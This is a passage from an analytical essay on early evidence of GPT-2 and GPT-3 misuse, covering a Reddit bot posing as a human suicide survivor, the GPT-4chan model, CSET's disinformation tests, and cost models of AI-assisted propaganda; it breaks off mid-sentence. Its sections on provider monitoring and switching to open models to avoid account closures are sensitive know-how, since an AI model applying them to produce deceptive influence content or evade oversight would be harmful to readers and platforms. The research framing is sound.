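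The stray labels suggest that nobody was checking the posts. When asked about a purchase made to keep up with the Joneses, the bot began, "There is no such thing as Jones, there are only humans." Some readers called it a bot, but others kept replying sincerely. It lasted more than a week on AskReddit, where people also write strange things, with no sign of a human editor, although Brown and colleagues had assumed that a bot with occasional lapses would need one.

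The reply that came closest to doing harm was about suicide. Someone had asked formerly suicidal people for advice, and thegentlemetre answered as one of them, crediting parents, teachers and friends. The reply received 157 upvotes and some heartfelt responses. Its content was harmless, but it presented a made-up experience to someone who wanted to hear from survivors. Nobody was checking the bot's posts, so it could as easily have posted something dangerous.

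There is little evidence of actual harm. The Next Web reported that other posts promoted conspiracy theories, but the one Gizmodo printed, about the Illuminati controlling humanity, was a reply to a request for a story that would keep people awake. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 120* lists Reddit users as the harmed party, but its only source is The Next Web's article, and it does not describe what happened to them.

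The account thegentlemetre is stronger evidence than Porr's blog that GPT-3 could do something new. It wrote long replies to questions that strangers had just asked, which a template bot can't do and a person can't do that fast. An operator who wanted to stay hidden could spread the same output over 100 accounts, each posting once every 100 minutes, but would need all 100 to look genuine.

In both incidents, the person using GPT-3 had no approved access. Porr got access through a student and the Reddit user through an app, so OpenAI's vetting of customers did not cover the people who decided what to do with the text. Control over the model still helped in the second case, because every reply depended on Ayfer's app, and the long posts stopped when Ayfer fixed it.

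### GPT-4chan

That remedy does not exist for a model whose weights are public. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, released GPT-4chan and described it in *This is the worst AI ever*. Kilcher had fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model from EleutherAI, on about three and a half years of posts from /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the forum 4chan. Kilcher then used the model to run bots on 4chan, where users eventually identified one as a bot.

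Kilcher also published the weights on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The site later restricted access, but another user posted copies on the Internet Archive and a file-sharing network. People who typed only "hi" into the model reported getting rants with slurs about immigrants and Black Americans.

GPT-4chan shows that one person could build a convincing extremist bot without OpenAI's permission. What the bots added to a board already full of such posts is less clear. One commenter on Kilcher's announcement remembered an old chat-room bot that looked for a rare word in each message and replied with a past message containing the same word. The commenter said that it used no machine learning and that dozens of people had believed it was human.

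### What OpenAI found among its own users

Public incidents come to light because someone notices or confesses, but OpenAI could also look at what its customers were doing. In March 2022 it reported that it had "detected and stopped hundreds of actors" trying to misuse GPT-3. Its rules and detection systems at first focused on dangers it expected, such as misleading political content. The abuse it found was much more varied and included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

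OpenAI's early risk assessments had given these misuses less prominence than influence operations, though OpenAI had listed spam as a possible misuse since February 2019. The recorded misuse counts against forecasts centred on state propaganda and suggests that the people most interested in GPT-3's text often wanted money or entertainment. Racist role-play that nobody else reads is a different problem from racist posts on a public forum, and OpenAI did not report how much of the racist text left the API.

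OpenAI could find only the misuse it could recognise. An advertisement for a miracle cure looks suspicious whoever wrote it, but a request for ten short posts against a tax could come from a troll farm or a local campaign, and the posts might be identical. The review is therefore better evidence that spam and abuse were common than that influence operations were rare.

"Hundreds" is also hard to interpret as a share of users. Tens of thousands of developers were using GPT-3 by March 2021, in more than 300 apps that together produced 4.5 billion words a day, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API*. If an actor is roughly equivalent to a developer, the share could be anywhere from 0.1% to nearly 10%, not counting actors OpenAI missed.

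The number of abusers also reveals nothing about how much they wrote. Suppose that 0.1% of the model's daily output had been propaganda, in comments of 50 words each. That would be

4,500,000,000 × 0.001 ÷ 50 = 90,000 comments a day

If all 400 employees of the Internet Research Agency had met the top quota of 200 comments a shift, they would have written 80,000 comments. The 0.1% figure is hypothetical, but even such a small share of GPT-3's output could have matched a large troll farm, at least in volume.

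OpenAI did not say what it counted as an actor, break the cases down by type or give dates, and nobody outside the company could check its account. It wrote that it was exploring ways to share statistics that year, but it did not begin regular threat reports until 2024. It was also describing its own paying customers, and it had recently dropped the waiting list for the API, citing more confidence in its ability to detect misuse. It therefore had a commercial interest in appearing able to do so.

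According to a footnote, OpenAI at first worried most about long texts, because people had written long misleading articles by hand in earlier influence operations. It therefore capped the length of GPT-3's output. In a pilot study of longer texts, it found that the caps had little effect on how often users broke its rules. It came to believe that short posts that amplify misleading content might be the greater risk.

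The Russian troll farm and Weiss's bot had also relied mainly on short comments. A cap on length does not stop such uses, and someone who wants a long article can ask for it in pieces.

### Harm without a bad actor

OpenAI was counting people who broke its rules, but Bender, Gebru and colleagues argued in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) that a language model can do harm even if everyone involved means well. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington. Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team until December 2020, when she announced that Google had fired her after a dispute over the paper (Tech Brew, *Emily M. Bender Talks Large Language Models and the Future of AI*, 2021). Searches for "large language models" rose sharply the following week.

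The argument starts with the training text, which for GPT-2 came from pages linked on Reddit. In a 2016 survey, 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. The text included 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 from banned Reddit forums. A model trained to predict such text also learns its prejudices, and can produce abusive passages from harmless prompts. Readers who belong to the groups the output demeans may be hurt. Other readers may have their stereotypes reinforced and treat people worse as a result. Some of the output then ends up in the training text of later models.

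The first half of this argument rests on direct measurements. For the GPT-3 paper, OpenAI tested the model on 388 occupations and found that it was more likely to follow 83% of them with a word for a man than with a word for a woman. The model also used "violent" and "terrorism" more often in connection with Islam than with other religions. The later steps are less certain, because Bender, Gebru and colleagues drew on research about how stereotypes affect people in general and did not measure whether anyone who read GPT-3's text went on to discriminate.

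Their other argument is that people misplace their trust in machine-written text. People understand language by imagining what the speaker means, even when a machine wrote the words. Bender, Gebru and colleagues called a language model a "stochastic parrot" because, in their view, it strings words together by probability "without any reference to meaning". Whether or not that description is fair, the danger to readers is that nobody is accountable for what they are reading.

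The researchers' clearest example of harm comes from machine translation. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated "good morning" in one of his posts as "attack them" in Hebrew. The harm was real, though nobody had set out to deceive anyone. But the case involved a translation system and a short phrase, so it is only indirect evidence about GPT-3. The researchers worried that more fluent output over longer passages would hide the clues that a translation had gone wrong.

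"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also listed deliberate misuse as a risk, in which bad actors use a model to produce large amounts of plausible text without caring whether it is true. Its examples included services that write students' term papers, the GPT-3 bot on Reddit, and extremists who might fill a message board with invented supporters so that potential recruits felt they had plenty of company. The paper suggested that this could be a cheap way to boost recruitment and might lead to violence, but it cited no group that had done it.

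The two kinds of harm call for different remedies. OpenAI could close a spammer's account, but that wouldn't remove a stereotype from an honest customer's product. Bender, Gebru and colleagues wanted developers to choose and document their training text much more carefully, and suggested research into watermarks, hidden signals that would make machine-written text detectable. They also warned that applications built to mimic humans convincingly risk extreme harm. With a watermark, the people who answered thegentlemetre's story of surviving suicide might have learned that a machine wrote it, whatever its operator had intended.

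## The Georgetown study and the claim of scale

The GPT-3 posts on Hacker News and Reddit came from individuals with no evident political aim. The larger fear was that organised propagandists would get the same tool and no longer be limited by how fast their writers could work.

Adkins and Hibbard, both cyber officers in the US Air Force, made an early version of this argument in *The Coming Automation of Propaganda* (2019), six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2. They called online influence work "slow, costly, and labor-intensive" because people had to run the accounts, write the posts and spend hours finding other people's posts to promote. They expected AI to take over much of this through "machine personas", programs that behave like ordinary users to push a story.

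In their example, somebody posts a faked video of New York police beating a man to death. Machine personas upvote comments that threaten violence and accuse anyone who doubts the video of helping a cover-up, and within hours the story reaches millions. Adkins and Hibbard thought a "talented lone wolf" could do this, but they reported no test. Written text plays a fairly small part in the example, since the story spreads mainly through the video and the early votes. Adkins and Hibbard also noted that anyone could already pay for a service that used large numbers of accounts to steer conversations on Reddit.

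### An infinite supply

*The Supply of Disinformation Will Soon Be Infinite* (DiResta, 2020) focuses on the writing. Renée DiResta, who studied influence operations at the Stanford Internet Observatory, starts the article with a Russian operation that failed because it was carelessly done. In 2016 a freelance writer called Alice Donovan began pitching articles to CounterPunch, a left-leaning website, which published a handful. An FBI report later suggested that Russian military intelligence had invented Donovan. CounterPunch's editors found that some of Donovan's articles seemed to be by Sophia Mangal, who turned out to be invented too. Mangal's supposed employer, a news centre covering Syria, had copied articles from The New Yorker and Arab News and put stolen photographs on its writers' profiles.

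Copied text and photographs are easy to search for, so the operators adapted. In September 2020 Facebook shut down an operation around PeaceData, a website belonging to the Internet Research Agency. The site used computer-generated faces for its invented staff and hired real American journalists to write original articles. The journalists didn't know whom they were working for, and some later gave interviews about it.

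DiResta expected GPT-3 to solve the propagandists' problem because it writes original text and can't talk to reporters. She predicted that operators much less capable than the Russian government could then produce an "essentially infinite" supply of fake posts and articles from untraceable sources. The comparison was with operations that needed people, such as China's. Its government reportedly paid commenters 50 cents a post, and by 2016 they were posting an estimated 450 million comments a year.

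The argument makes one claim about volume and another about clues. The claim about clues is better supported, because DiResta could point to operations that plagiarism had exposed. On volume, DiResta had GPT-3 write parts of the article and found that its text rambled and could drift into nonsense, though a person could "quickly and easily polish and post" the result. If someone has to polish each post, that person's time limits how many can be produced.

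DiResta also wrote that very few of the Syrian centre's articles reached a mass audience, but she counted spreading cynicism or confusion as a success for a propagandist. Propagandists may well see it that way, but this standard makes the forecast hard to test, because a campaign that persuades nobody could still count as a success.

### A person at each end

In *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, a CSET report from May 2021, Ben Buchanan, Andrew Lohn, Micah Musser and Katerina Sedova tested GPT-3's writing on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. They had free access to the model.

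CSET studied what it called a human-machine team, in which a person writes the prompt, GPT-3 writes drafts, and a person chooses among the drafts and edits them. If the drafts are poor, the operator can change the prompt and try again. CSET found that GPT-3 was often capable on its own but considerably better with "an adept operator and editor".

The Georgetown study concluded that GPT-3 would not replace all the people in a disinformation operation, but could help them produce messages of moderate to high quality on a much greater scale. The researchers wrote that "no currently existing autonomous system could replace the entirety of the IRA" (the Internet Research Agency), as quoted in Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021). Buchanan told Axios that GPT-3's real power lay in scale, because operators could try many variants of a message.

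CSET called its results a low-end estimate, since a hostile government would have more money and fewer scruples. That is reasonable for a government, but an amateur might well do worse, because the operators in this study were researchers who knew how to steer the model.

### Six writing jobs

GPT-3 did best at what CSET called narrative reiteration, writing many short messages on one theme. Given a set of tweets denying climate change, it wrote more of the same. CSET concluded that it "excels with little human involvement" at this task. Musser told SC Media that GPT-3 still tended to wander off the subject in long texts, but this hardly matters for tweets because they are so short. Of the tasks tested, this one is closest to the work behind the troll farm's daily quota, and it is the one where an operator could most plausibly cut back on editing.

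Narrative elaboration was harder. GPT-3 had to turn a headline into a whole article in the style of The New York Times, The Epoch Times or China's Global Times. CSET scored the articles with its own classifier, a program that judged which outlet a text resembled. Only 52% of the attempts at The New York Times passed, according to an interview with Lohn on CSET's website. If the classifier was choosing among the three outlets, random guessing would have passed about 33%.

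The researchers got much better results by fine-tuning GPT-2. In Breaking Defense's *Researchers Warn Of ‘Dangerous’ Artificial Intelligence-Generated Disinformation At Scale* (2021), Lohn said it took a much smaller dataset and half an hour of training to turn the model into "a New York Times writer". So for this task, a fine-tuned model that anyone could download beat the much larger GPT-3, which OpenAI kept behind its API. Weiss's Medicaid bot was earlier evidence for the same conclusion.

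This kind of classifier measures style. It doesn't measure whether a story is true, coherent or convincing, and its scores may depend on superficial habits such as how an outlet refers to officials. Lohn cautioned that the scores came from CSET's own program, and he wasn't sure how many propagandists would want long articles.

The study also found that extreme headlines controlled GPT-3's output better than neutral headlines, which produced more varied and less consistent articles. This makes GPT-3 more useful to an extremist than to someone imitating a moderate newspaper.

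For narrative manipulation, GPT-3 had to rewrite a news article with a different slant. One example came from an Associated Press report on the storming of the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, whose headline was that Donald Trump had not asked his supporters to disperse. In *Disinformation at Scale*, their talk at the Black Hat security conference that year, Lohn and Musser showed GPT-3's version, which was headed "President Trump is Rightfully Disappointed" and described a president who wanted his supporters to be peaceful.

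CSET judged that GPT-3 did this job "reasonably well" but acknowledged that its study of the task was small. Lohn's interviewer thought the results read more like new, often vague articles on a similar subject than like rewrites of the original. That could be a problem for a propagandist, because much of the value of starting from an Associated Press report is that its facts can be checked.

Narrative seeding means inventing the beginnings of a conspiracy theory. The researchers used QAnon, which grew out of cryptic posts by an anonymous "Q" who claimed inside knowledge of the government. When they gave GPT-3 some of these posts and asked for more, it produced a similar list of leading questions, names and one-word lines. CSET found that GPT-3 could easily mimic the style. A style made of hints and gaps suits a model that has trouble staying coherent, though it is also easy for a person to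 imitate. According to Vice, the researchers didn't test the posts on the public for ethical reasons, so they could not say whether anyone would have followed the new Q.

The fifth job, narrative wedging, was to write messages aimed at members of a particular group, such as a race or a religion, to divide them from others or get them to act. With a person working on the prompts, the team could produce credible messages "in just minutes". GPT-3 used stereotypes and racist language in these messages, which CSET found especially worrying.

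The Internet Research Agency had also done this job, with pages such as Blacktivist, and with GPT-3 its staff might not have needed to study American comments as much. But a stereotype is useful only to a propagandist who wants to insult a group. In a message supposedly from a member of the group, it could easily expose the writer as an outsider, so someone who knows the group would still have to check the message.

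Vice reported that GPT-3 and a human operator could help turn online activity into real-world action. CSET's rating covers the messages, which seemed credible and took little time to write, but not what members of the targeted groups did after reading them.

These ratings are a useful guide to where GPT-3 was strong, but phrases such as "performs well" have no unit. Testing the claim of scale requires comparing GPT-3's output with what a paid writer produces in the same time, and the ratings don't allow that.

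### Five messages about China

The sixth job was persuasion, and it produced the study's best-known result. The researchers had GPT-3 write short arguments for and against two policies, withdrawing American troops from Afghanistan and imposing sanctions on China. People selected the messages, and survey respondents read some of them before giving their views. The percentage of respondents who opposed sanctions doubled after they read five messages against sanctions.

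Lohn and Musser showed some of the messages at Black Hat. One called sanctions "senseless self-harm" and warned that they would make it harder for China to cooperate on climate change. Another, supporting sanctions, criticized President Obama for failing to stand up to China over hacking and urged President Trump not to repeat the mistake. It seems aimed at Republicans, and CSET describes tailoring messages to people's politics as part of the task. It also treats Trump as the sitting president, so it would have been out of date when the report came out. GPT-3's training text ended before the pandemic, so an operator who wanted the model to write about current events had to describe them in the prompt.

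How impressive a doubling is depends on where it starts. CSET's summary of the study gives only the ratio.

| Opposed to sanctions without the messages | Opposed after a doubling | Extra opponents per 100 readers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 5 |
| 10% | 20% | 10 |
| 20% | 40% | 20 |

The table's starting points are hypothetical. Any of the three shifts would be large for five tweets, but the last is four times as large as the first. A campaign manager would care about the right-hand column.

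The comparison group matters as much. Comparing people who read the messages with people who read nothing can show that the messages had an effect, but not that the effect depended on GPT-3, since five messages by a person might have worked equally well. Lohn and Musser acknowledged this, telling SC Media that they could not yet say whether GPT-3 was as convincing as a human writer, or whether any tweet that mentioned any argument would sway people in the same way. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) later compared GPT-3's text with real propaganda in *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda*.

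SC Media also said the subjects don't generally inflame partisan feeling. Kreps and colleagues had found that GPT-2's news stories did not change readers' opinions on immigration or the border wall. CSET's messages, unlike those stories, were written to persuade, but the subject probably explains part of the difference. Many Americans have no firm opinion about sanctions on China, and an argument against them may be the first they have heard on the subject. Respondents also gave their opinions in the same survey in which they read the messages, so the result doesn't show whether they still held the new opinion a week later.

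Since people chose the five messages, the survey tested people working with GPT-3, which is a fair model of how a propagandist would work. But GPT-3 saves almost no time on a job this small, because anyone who can recognise five good short arguments can probably write them in a morning. The time saved becomes important only if a campaign needs thousands of different messages.

### What a usable post costs

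The Georgetown study did not estimate what any of its six tasks would cost. A simple cost calculation with made-up figures shows which figures matter.

Suppose a writer earns $10 an hour and produces five posts in that time, so each post costs $2.00. If the same person instead reviews 60 GPT-3 drafts an hour, each draft costs one cent to generate, and half of them are usable, the hour costs $10.00 in wages and $0.60 in drafts and yields 30 posts, or about $0.35 each.

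In general, if w is the hourly wage, r the number of drafts a reviewer gets through in an hour, d the price of a draft and p the usable share, then a usable post costs

(w/r + d) / p

The team is cheaper than the writer as long as this is below $2.00. With these figures it is cheaper whenever p is above

(10/60 + 0.01) / 2.00 = 0.088

or about 9%. So the reviewer could throw away ten of every eleven drafts and still come out slightly ahead.

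That remarkably low threshold comes from the assumption that a person can deal with a draft in one minute and needs twelve to write a post. The minute has to include writing the prompt and any editing. If the reviewer is slower, the result changes a good deal:

| Drafts reviewed per hour | Speed compared with writing | Cost per post if half are usable | Usable share needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
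| 60 | 12 times | $0.35 | 9% |
| 30 | 6 times | $0.69 | 17% |
| 10 | 2 times | $2.02 | 51% |

The price of the drafts hardly affects the cost of a post. At 60 drafts an hour, making GPT-3 free would lower that cost from 35 cents to 33.

Even in the favourable case, the same money buys between five and six times as many posts. That is a big improvement for a manager with a fixed budget, but it falls well short of an infinite supply because a person still reads everything.

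### Musser's estimates

Musser, one of the four CSET researchers, later replaced the invented figures with the best available real ones in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023). Musser noted that hardly anyone had modelled these costs before, although participants in a 2020 workshop had disagreed about whether human labour might be cheaper than GPT-3.

The wages come from press reports and job advertisements for Russian operations, and range from $1.41 to $9.53 an hour in 2022 dollars. Reported output ranges from five to 25 posts an hour. To account for the uncertainty, Musser ran 10,000 simulations, drawing a random value for each quantity from its range and calculating the costs each time. A human-written post cost $0.44 on average, with a minimum of $0.06 and a maximum of $1.91. The $2.00 in the example is slightly above that maximum. Musser notes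 that the average happens to be close to the 50 cents that Chinese commenters supposedly earned.

Musser found that a language model starts to save money when about 25% of its drafts are usable. In 95% of the runs, this threshold fell between 12% and 51%. Nearly all of that spread comes from the reviewer's speed, which Musser assumed to be between two and ten times a writer's. The example's 9% is below this range because it assumes a reviewer who is twelve times as fast as a writer.

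Nobody had measured how fast propagandists review drafts, so Musser took the range from studies of programmers who use AI to suggest lines of code. Checking a fake American's tweet might be quicker or slower than checking code, because the reviewer has to judge whether the tweet sounds right and can't test it as a programmer can. The 25% figure is a sensible central guess, but the evidence doesn't support that much precision.

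The usable share is just as uncertain, and it depends on the task. Weiss kept just under half of the comments that the smallest GPT-2 wrote about Medicaid, which would be well above Musser's average threshold. Kreps and McCain kept three of 20 news stories, or 15%, which would fall below it, though they wanted only the most convincing ones. For GPT-3, Musser cites a set of 18 propaganda articles, 16 of which were at least on the right subject, and admits that this is a low bar. By these figures, GPT-2 could already make short posts cheaper to produce in 2019, but savings on long articles were doubtful until GPT-3 existed.

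If 75% of drafts are usable, Musser's model predicts a saving of about two-thirds, or $3 million, over a campaign of 10 million tweets. The 95% range is $430,000 to $9.4 million. Campaigns of that size are rare. Musser roughly estimated from file sizes that, in the data Twitter had released on state-linked operations between October 2018 and December 2021, only those of Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey exceeded 10 million tweets. Twitter's releases were patchy, so the true number of such campaigns is probably higher. But some of the tweets he counted were automated quotations from the Quran, which already cost almost nothing to produce.

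The saving on the Internet Research Agency's 10.4 million tweets would have been roughly $3 million, an amount the wider operation spent in about ten weeks. A small group that needs 1,000 posts would save around $300.

Musser's model covers only the cost of drafting. Musser points out that running a network of fake accounts may cost more than writing for it, and a language model does little to reduce that cost. Musser's model also leaves out the benefit of varied, idiomatic text, which would be useful to propagandists even if it cost the same to produce. They often save time by pasting the same text repeatedly or writing in awkward English, and investigators have caught many of them by spotting such text. Musser's analysis here supports DiResta's point about clues.

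### Closing accounts and building models

Musser also estimated the cost to a propagandist when a company such as OpenAI detects misuse and closes an account. The propagandist can usually return with a new account, so Musser assumed that each detection wastes between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time, or about $7 on average.

If human writers are the only alternative and 75% of the model's drafts are usable, the company would have to catch about 4% of drafts to make human writers cheaper than the model. It would then be closing an account about every 25 drafts. Below a detection rate of about 0.1% per draft, account closures would add little to the propagandist's costs.

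Monitoring becomes much less effective once somebody publishes a comparable model, because propagandists can switch if monitoring would cost them more than switching. If the open model's drafts are usable 70% of the time, against 75% for the private one, even perfectly judged monitoring adds at most $740,000 to the cost of a campaign of 10 million tweets, compared with the $3 million that the private model saves. CSET's success with a fine-tuned GPT-2 suggests that GPT-3 had an open rival for some tasks from the start.

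DiResta expected hostile countries to build copies of GPT-3, and CSET thought China and Russia could almost certainly do so. Musser asked whether it would be worth the cost. Training GPT-3 had cost an estimated $4.6 million, while adapting an open model might cost $600 by 2023. If the adapted model produced usable drafts 85% of the time and a newly trained model always did, the new model would pay for itself only after about 410 million posts.

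China's estimated 448 million comments a year would just pass that mark. But the people who write them are thought to be scattered across many government offices, none of which would recover the cost of a model. Musser concluded that states had little economic reason to train one in secret for propaganda alone. This conclusion does not address whether a model built to persuade would do so better than a general one. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), by DiResta, Musser, Sedova and others, left that question open.

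### From cheaper drafts to a flood

CSET's experiments and Musser's model give good reason to think that GPT-3 could lower the cost of drafting short posts. The flooded internet DiResta describes is an inference from that, and Lohn and Musser's own figures show how much more than cheaper drafting it would require.

At Black Hat, the Georgetown researchers estimated what it would take for GPT-3 to write 1% of all tweets, or about 8.5 million a day. The processors to run the model cost around $50 an hour and a tweet took 1.5 seconds to generate, so each tweet cost about two cents. Writing 8.5 million a day would take 150 copies of GPT-3 running constantly, at $65 million a year. It would also take 350,000 accounts, if each posted once an hour.

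A government could afford $65 million, but that covers only the machines, not people to review the drafts. If each reviewer read 60 drafts an hour and found half of them usable, as in the example, the work would take more than 35,000 people working eight-hour days, compared with the Internet Research Agency's 400 employees. At $10 an hour, the reviewers' wages would come to about $1 billion a year.

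A propagandist therefore has to choose between careful selection and enormous volume, and the evidence for quality comes mostly from selected messages. The respondents who changed their minds about China had read messages that people selected. CSET found that GPT-3 could write tweets on a theme with little help, which makes unreviewed posting more plausible for that task than for the others. Musser thought pure automation might suit a campaign meant to distract, because the quality of each post hardly matters. But such a campaign needs its 350,000 accounts to stay active, and CSET recommended targeting fake accounts rather than trying to identify who or what wrote the text.

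CSET described the flood as a matter of "plausibility—but not inevitability", and was unsure whether governments would choose to automate at all. Musser suggested that they might not, because some propaganda offices may be rewarded for having a large staff and many may be content with methods that already work. Analysts had predicted a wave of Russian deepfake videos in 2018, but years later such videos were still a minor part of Russian operations, even though the technology existed. *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a review of AI's role in the 2024 elections, likewise found that the predicted outsized effects did not happen, partly because it is difficult to persuade large numbers of people, however little the text costs to produce.

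By then, some operators had evidently stopped reading drafts before posting them. Musser cites networks of Twitter accounts that in April 2023 were posting the stock sentence that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, uses to decline a request. The repeated sentence made the accounts as easy to search for as Alice Donovan's copied paragraphs.

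## Extremist text and the claim of polarisation

Researchers also feared that GPT-2 and GPT-3 would help extremists win recruits and turn political groups further against each other. Both fears concern how generated text affects the people who read it, but most of the early evidence was about the text the models could produce.

### From hours of training to a short prompt

In 2019 Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie, of the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism, collected four sets of extremist writing: white supremacist, Islamist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist. They fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 on each set and checked whether its output matched that set's ideology.

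They found no good way to score ideology directly, so they listed the ten most distinctive terms in each model's output and used software to group the texts by topic and see whether the groups matched the ideologies. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* quotes their conclusion that fine-tuned models "can produce substantively consistent text". They also found that fine-tuning on a narrow set of texts tended to make GPT-2's writing seem more human.

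Distinctive terms and topics measure vocabulary and subject matter. A model could score well on both by stringing together a movement's favourite words without making much sense, or by copying its training text. The results are good evidence that GPT-2 learned how members of each movement talk, but not that a member would have found the text convincing.

A year later, *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (McGuffie and Newhouse, 2020) showed that GPT-3 could do similar work from a few examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning. The model wrote manifestos, answered questions as a believer in a conspiracy theory would, and produced forum threads in which several invented users replied to each other. It also wrote extremist comments in Russian from English instructions, though with more grammatical mistakes than in English. The published examples all came from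 the first or second attempt at a prompt, so they were much less hand-picked than those in the early news experiments. But McGuffie and Newhouse did not score the output or report how often it failed.

Prompting GPT-3 required less skill and much less data than fine-tuning GPT-2. To get convincing manifestos from GPT-2, the Middlebury researchers needed a large collection of real ones and 10 to 12 hours of training on a modest rented computer. The resulting model could write little besides manifestos, and another ideology required another model. With GPT-3, a user could switch from one movement to another by pasting different posts into the prompt.

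It is easy to exaggerate how much skill prompting GPT-3 saved compared with fine-tuning GPT-2. The 10 to 12 hours were computer time, not labour, and Weiss, a self-described novice, had fine-tuned GPT-2 with free code. Prompting mainly saved the work of collecting the training text. It also added an obstacle, since OpenAI could cut off an extremist's access to GPT-3 but not to GPT-2.

### Would the text radicalise anyone?

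McGuffie and Newhouse defined radicalisation as a process in which people become increasingly committed to violent extremism. In the fuller description they borrowed from the Danish security service, a person questions the existing order, adopts a more extreme view of the world, builds an identity around it, feels responsible for changing things and becomes willing to use violence.

McGuffie and Newhouse judged GPT-3's output by four features that earlier research had linked to radicalisation. Radicalising content builds a strong group identity, makes a movement look large and active, works well on anonymous forums, and repeats stories that stir people's feelings. They thought GPT-3 could produce such content.

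No readers took part in the study, however, so it did not test whether the text could radicalise people. Its summary lists an evaluation of the output's "efficacy" in doing so, but its conclusion recommends a survey to find out how believable and effective such text is. McGuffie and Newhouse also acknowledged that most research on online radicalisation consists of case studies, and that nobody knows precisely how much online radicalisation contributes to violence. Even a perfect imitation of a recruiter's posts would therefore have an uncertain effect.

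Extremists also had plenty of text already. The Middlebury researchers had trained GPT-2 on existing manifestos, and they modelled some of their GPT-3 prompts on Iron March, a neo-Nazi forum that ran from 2011 to 2017. Someone who wants to circulate a manifesto can copy a real one, which may also be notorious because of its author's crimes.

McGuffie and Newhouse answered that people are generally radicalised more through social contact, or what looks like it, than through manifestos. An old manifesto can't reply to a newcomer or make an empty forum look busy. One person with GPT-3 might be able to fake all of a forum's members, and newcomers who found only agreement there might come to see violence as normal.

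This is the best argument that GPT-3 gave extremists something new. The bot thegentlemetre made it more plausible by drawing sincere replies from strangers on Reddit for over a week. But the Middlebury researchers had GPT-3 write whole threads, with no real newcomer taking part. GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens at once, so over a long acquaintance it would have lost earlier details unless someone kept re-entering them. Invented members also can't meet anyone, whereas the users of Iron March, a forum that several violent groups grew out of, sought advice from fighters in Ukraine and tried to set up local chapters in other countries.

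Their other arguments concerned volume and copies of the model. They said GPT-3 could write far more than human propagandists. CREST's *Artificial Intelligence and Extremism*, from a British centre for research on security threats, likewise warned that fewer people could produce much more propaganda in less time. Greater volume hardly matters for manifestos, because few are needed, but it matters more for conversation, because every newcomer needs separate replies.

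McGuffie and Newhouse considered OpenAI's safeguards strong and were more worried about similar models that lacked them. As they predicted, such models appeared, including Kilcher's GPT-4chan, but nobody measured whether it made any of 4chan's users more extreme.

They also thought machine-written propaganda might fail, because extremists tend to be suspicious and may trust only people they can verify once they know that posts may be fake. But people who distrust the mainstream media may be more open to whatever they read in its place. The study did not test either possibility.

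*Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible?* later tested whether experts found machine-written extremist text believable, using posts in the style of an incel forum (incels are men who resent women over their own lack of sexual relationships) and paragraphs in the style of ISIS magazines. The experts rated the texts as highly credible, and even leading specialists were confused by them. This is impressive because outsiders easily get these groups' jargon wrong. But the ratings don't show that the texts would draw readers closer to joining such groups.

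### Disagreement and dislike

Political scientists call the dislike between groups, as distinct from their disagreement about issues, affective polarisation. They often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). If W is a person's rating of a party, that person's affective polarisation is

A = W(own party) − W(other party)

Someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 25 has a score of 50. The score rises if they come to like their own party more or the other party less, even if their views on taxes or immigration stay the same.

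*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes how far apart the parties are on an issue from how far apart people think they are. People often have a distorted idea of what the other side believes, and a propagandist could distort it further without changing anyone's own opinion.

Kreps and McCain wrote for Brookings that the Russian troll farm aimed to entrench attitudes rather than change them, and the fear is that language models would make this easier. An operator picks a group, writes the way its members do about the threat from the other side, and posts under an account that seems to belong to one of them. Other accounts do the same to the opposing group, and both groups become angrier and more certain. The Georgetown researchers found that GPT-3, with a person's help, could write such messages for dozens of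 groups, which would let a small staff run many of these campaigns at once.

Trolls may also influence people without persuading them of anything, by posing as members of the opposing party. In *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency’s impact on the political attitudes*, Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019) suggested that people who see a friend arguing online with such a troll may conclude that the whole party is like the troll.

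In the article that Al Majalla reposted, Kreps and McCain suggested another cause of polarisation. They expected a flood of fake news to destroy trust in the media and government, which would worsen "political paralysis and polarization", but they did not measure this effect.

None of the early studies of GPT-2 or GPT-3 measured polarisation over time. In *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* and the Georgetown study, people read the text and gave their opinions in the same survey, and the Middlebury studies did not test the text on readers.

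An adequate test would begin by asking members of both parties how strongly they held their views and how they felt about each other. A yes-or-no question would not detect a change in someone who already supported a border wall and came to support it more strongly. Researchers would then randomly assign people to see model-written partisan messages, human-written ones or none, preferably in their usual feeds for several weeks. They would ask the same questions at the end and again a month or more later. Including human-written messages would show whether the model's messages had a greater effect, and the later survey would show whether any increase in hostility lasted.

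Bail and colleagues thought that sending troll-style messages to people on a real platform might be the most valid way to study the Russian campaign, but they considered it highly unethical. The evidence therefore comes from observing people who encountered real trolls and from experiments with milder or friendlier messages.

### What the troll farm's posts did

Bail and colleagues had surveyed 1,239 Republican and Democratic Twitter users in October and November 2017 for another purpose. Twitter later gave them a list of the Russian agency's accounts, so they could see who had contact with one between the two surveys. They compared changes in six measures. Two were about dislike: the feeling thermometer, and whether people would be unhappy to have a member of the other party as a colleague, friend or in-law. Two were about political views, and two were about which political accounts people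 followed.

Contact with the trolls had no significant effect on any of the six measures. The trolls had mostly reached people with one-sided Twitter feeds and a strong interest in politics, who had little room to become more partisan. Even among users who interacted with the trolls, those interactions made up only about 0.1% of their likes, mentions and retweets.

The main comparison was small, however. Only 44 people first came into contact with a troll between the surveys, against 1,106 who had no contact. For a simple comparison of two groups, the smallest effect that researchers have an 80% chance of detecting, in standard deviations, is about

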